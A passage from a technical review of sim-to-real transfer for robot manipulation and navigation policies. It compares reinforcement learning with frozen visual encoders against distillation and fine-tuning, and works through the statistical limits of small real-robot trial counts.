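| Peg-Insertion | Distillation, unfrozen encoder | 74.6% | 6.7% | 30 |
| Push-T | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Push-T | Distillation, frozen encoder | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Push-T | Distillation, unfrozen encoder | 92.1% | 16.7% | 30 |
| Pick-Cube | DRIFT | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Pick-Cube | Distillation, frozen encoder | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |

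The methods had similar success rates in simulation but differed widely on the two harder real-robot tasks. Across all three tasks, real-robot success averaged 81% for DRIFT and 51% for distillation with the frozen encoder.

### What 30 trials can show

DRIFT inserted the peg in 20 of 30 attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a success rate, shows how uncertain this result is. With p = k/n as the observed rate and z = 1.96, its endpoints are

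[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For k = 20 and n = 30, p is 0.667 and z² is 3.84. The first two terms sum to 0.667 + 0.064 = 0.731. The square root is √(0.00741 + 0.00107) = 0.0921, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.180. Dividing 0.731 ± 0.180 by 1.128 gives an interval from 48.8% to 80.8%. For the distilled policy's 7 successes in 30, the interval is 11.8% to 40.9%.

The two intervals don't overlap, and a gap this large between equally good policies would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The same is true of Push-T. The effect of unfreezing the encoder is less certain. If unfreezing made no difference, a gap at least as large as 7 successes against 2 would arise about 15% of the time, and one at least as large as 9 against 5 about 36% of the time. The difference is borderline statistically significant when the two tasks are combined.

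Small differences need far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same calculation gives these limits for two policies with success rates on either side of 50%:

| Trials per policy | Smallest difference the test will usually detect |
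|---|---|
| 10 | 59 percentage points |
| 20 | 43 percentage points |
| 30 | 36 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, reports that 10 to 20 trials is the most common number in the field. Grading partial progress can reduce the number required. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure.

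These calculations assume independent trials, but trials that share an operator or a continuous run of the robot may succeed or fail together. The intervals also describe one trained policy, not the method that produced it. Marangola and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds, tested each seed five times on the robot, and reported the best seed. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor DRIFT, but the scores reflect a good training run rather than a typical one.

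### Learner, encoder or randomization

The main comparison in *One Phase Is Enough* varies the learning method but keeps the same frozen encoder, so it is evidence for reinforcement learning rather than for freezing the encoder. *Squint* provides similar evidence without a pre-trained encoder. Its policies succeeded in 73 of 80 real attempts, compared with 53 of 80 for distilled policies. Distilled policies can also transfer well, however. The humanoid in *VIRAL* learned its visual policy partly by this kind of distillation and succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials.

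Marangola and colleagues also tested Peg-Insertion and Push-T in simulation with heavier or larger objects, new positions, sudden pushes and altered camera views. Distillation lost about 42% of its success under these shifts, and DRIFT lost about 14%. None of the shifts changed textures or lighting, so DRIFT's advantage here comes largely from handling unfamiliar positions and physics better. The same ability could also explain much of its advantage on the real robot.

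In another real-world test, policies trained to lift one black cube had to lift four unfamiliar objects. DRIFT succeeded in 88.8% of 80 attempts and distillation in 50.0%. The objects differed from the cube in both shape and appearance, so the test can't separate their effects.

On the real robot, DRIFT's internal features stayed closer to their range in simulation than the other policy's did. Both policies used the same encoder, so the difference must come from the layers after it or from the situations each policy encountered.

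The evidence about freezing itself comes only from the distilled policies, and even there the cause is uncertain. Because updating the encoder is slower, the unfrozen student trained on less experience under an equal computing budget. However, its success rate was only 1.5 to 4 points lower in simulation, compared with the 13 to 17 points it lost on the robot. This pattern would be expected if training on renders made the encoder less suitable for camera images. The robot tests did not include reinforcement learning with an unfrozen encoder or with one learned from pixels. Every policy trained with domain randomization, so the study did not measure how well the encoder would have worked without it.

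A comparison of seven frozen encoders on Peg-Insertion is stronger evidence that the choice of encoder matters. It used DRIFT's reinforcement learning with all seven, then tested the best three from simulation in 30 real-robot trials each.

| Frozen encoder | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small vision transformer | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| DINOv3, convolutional network | 73.4% | 3.3% |
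| SigLIP2, vision transformer | 73.2% | 10.0% |

The second encoder is named DINOv3 but has a different architecture, and it succeeded in only one of 30 attempts. Freezing an encoder pre-trained on a large, varied image collection is evidently not enough for transfer to a real robot, even with randomized training scenes. Both networks that performed worse were larger than the best one, so being too small can't explain their results. The cause could be the form of their features or how the attention module processes them.

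In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse on a humanoid robot that had to walk to a bowl and pick it up. They trained the policy by behavior cloning on 150,000 simulated demonstrations. With frozen DINOv3 features, it succeeded in 67% of simulated attempts and 17 of 30 real ones. With SigLIP, it succeeded in 42% of simulated attempts and none of 10 real ones.

Such failures can also have causes unrelated to vision. When the researchers kept DINOv3 but had the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position, real success again fell to 0 of 10, as it had when they changed the encoder. Refining the original DINOv3 policy by reinforcement learning clearly improved success in simulation, from 67% to 83%, but real success rose only from 17 to 22 of 30, a difference small enough to be chance.

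### Navigation in real homes

Navigation is an easier test of sim-to-real transfer than peg insertion because the robot touches nothing and can correct its course. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2024) trained agents to find named objects, using frozen DINOv2 patch features and a transformer with a memory of earlier views. The agents learned through distributed PPO in 10,000 simulated houses for the LoCoBot robot and 150,000 for the Stretch. Both robots then searched real homes that were not used in training.

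| Robot | Agent | Success on the robot | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | PoliFormer | 80.0% | 15 |
| LoCoBot | Phone2Proc, fine-tuned on a scan of the test home | 66.7% | 15 |
| LoCoBot | ProcTHOR agent | 26.7% | 15 |
| Stretch | PoliFormer | 83.3% | 18 |
| Stretch | SPOC, trained by imitation | 50.0% | 18 |

PoliFormer clearly beat the ProcTHOR agent, but its lead over Phone2Proc was only two tasks. A gap as large as its lead over SPOC would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Zeng and colleagues state that keeping the encoder frozen in simulation is important for transfer, but they report no test with an unfrozen one. Their agents also trained with randomized textures and altered images, and in far more houses than the ProcTHOR agents of Srivastava and colleagues, which each trained in one. Frozen features can therefore transfer well, but the result does not establish that freezing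 caused the good transfer.

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared encoders more directly. Their 348 experiments covered five encoders, five tasks and three robots, with 110 hours of work on hardware. For navigation, an agent trained with PPO in scans of 800 buildings was tested in a real apartment it had never visited, where it had to reach the place shown in a photograph. Manipulation policies learned by behavior cloning from 30 to 150 demonstrations. For policies trained only in simulation, the table gives success in simulation and then on the robot.

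| Encoder | Navigation | Open a drawer | Pick up a bottle | Reach a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pixels, with augmentation | 35% / 10% | 37% / 30% | 11% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| R3M, frozen | 25% / 20% | 37% / 10% | 87% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| CLIP, frozen | 39% / 20% | 40% / 27% | 77% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| MVP, frozen | 60% / 50% | 50% / 13% | 70% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| VC-1 Base, frozen | 61% / 60% | 57% / 23% | 80% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
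| VC-1 Large, frozen | 60% / 90% | 50% / 23% | 77% / 0% | 97% / 0% |

The navigation scores on the real robot come from 10 episodes each. The 95% Wilson interval is 60% to 98% for 9 successes in 10, and 2% to 40% for 1 in 10. VC-1 Large therefore did better than the network trained from pixels, but the order of the three best encoders is uncertain. VC-1's pre-training images included videos of house interiors, which may have made the apartment more familiar.

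The manipulation policies mostly failed, and frozen encoders had no advantage on the drawer task. Policies failed even at reaching, which involves no contact and allowed an error of 5 centimeters, so wrong values for friction between objects can't be the main cause. Silwal and colleagues made the simulated scenes look like the real ones but did not carefully match the robot's dynamics or the camera's exact position, both of which DRIFT's developers matched. Navigation policies transferred better, but they differed from the manipulation policies in both their learning method and the amount and variety of their training data, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

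Simulation was more useful for predicting the real-world performance of manipulation policies trained on real demonstrations. Across encoders and tasks, success in simulation and success on hardware had a correlation of about 0.9. Much of this correlation comes from differences between tasks, because reaching was easy and pushing a cube was hard in both settings. Within a single task, the correlation across the five encoders was 0.66 to 0.79 in the main results. An appendix lists MVP's score for pushing the real cube as 30%, instead of the 46% in the main results, and the lower score would make that task's correlation negative.

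### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on hardware

Silwal and colleagues also compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of VC-1 Large after training in simulation. In the real apartment, the frozen encoder succeeded in 9 of 10 episodes without augmentation and 8 with it, while the fine-tuned encoder succeeded in 6 without augmentation and 9 with it. Ten episodes are too few to distinguish any of these scores. On the cube-pushing task, fine-tuning in simulation raised scores on the real robot by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the size of the encoder, the use of augmentation and which of two inconsistent tables is right. All the scores were low, but the effect of fine-tuning was in the opposite direction to the one in DRIFT's distillation tests.

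*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides the strongest real-robot evidence against freezing the pre-trained visual encoder. A robot learned to pour water using real demonstrations recorded in 32 environments, each with its own objects. It was then scored from 0 to 1 in eight new environments with unfamiliar objects.

| Encoder | Score in new environments |
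|---|---|
| DINOv2, fully fine-tuned | 0.90 |
| DINOv2, small trainable additions (LoRA) | 0.72 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.00 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | 0.03 |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A score of zero suggests that the policy with the frozen encoder never learned the task, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much success that policy would lose when a scene changes. It does show that a fine-tuned encoder can work well in unfamiliar rooms. The training data may explain the difference from DRIFT's result. Fine-tuning on camera images from 32 environments favors features that don't depend on the room, whereas fine-tuning on renders can make the encoder rely on features specific to the simulator.

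More recent hardware tests under changed lighting tend to compare encoders rather than ways of training them. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tested imitation policies in dimmer light and with added objects, and its own encoder had the highest success rate under every change. An encoder from the vision-language model Qwen3.5 sometimes kept a larger share of its original success rate, but that original rate was much lower.
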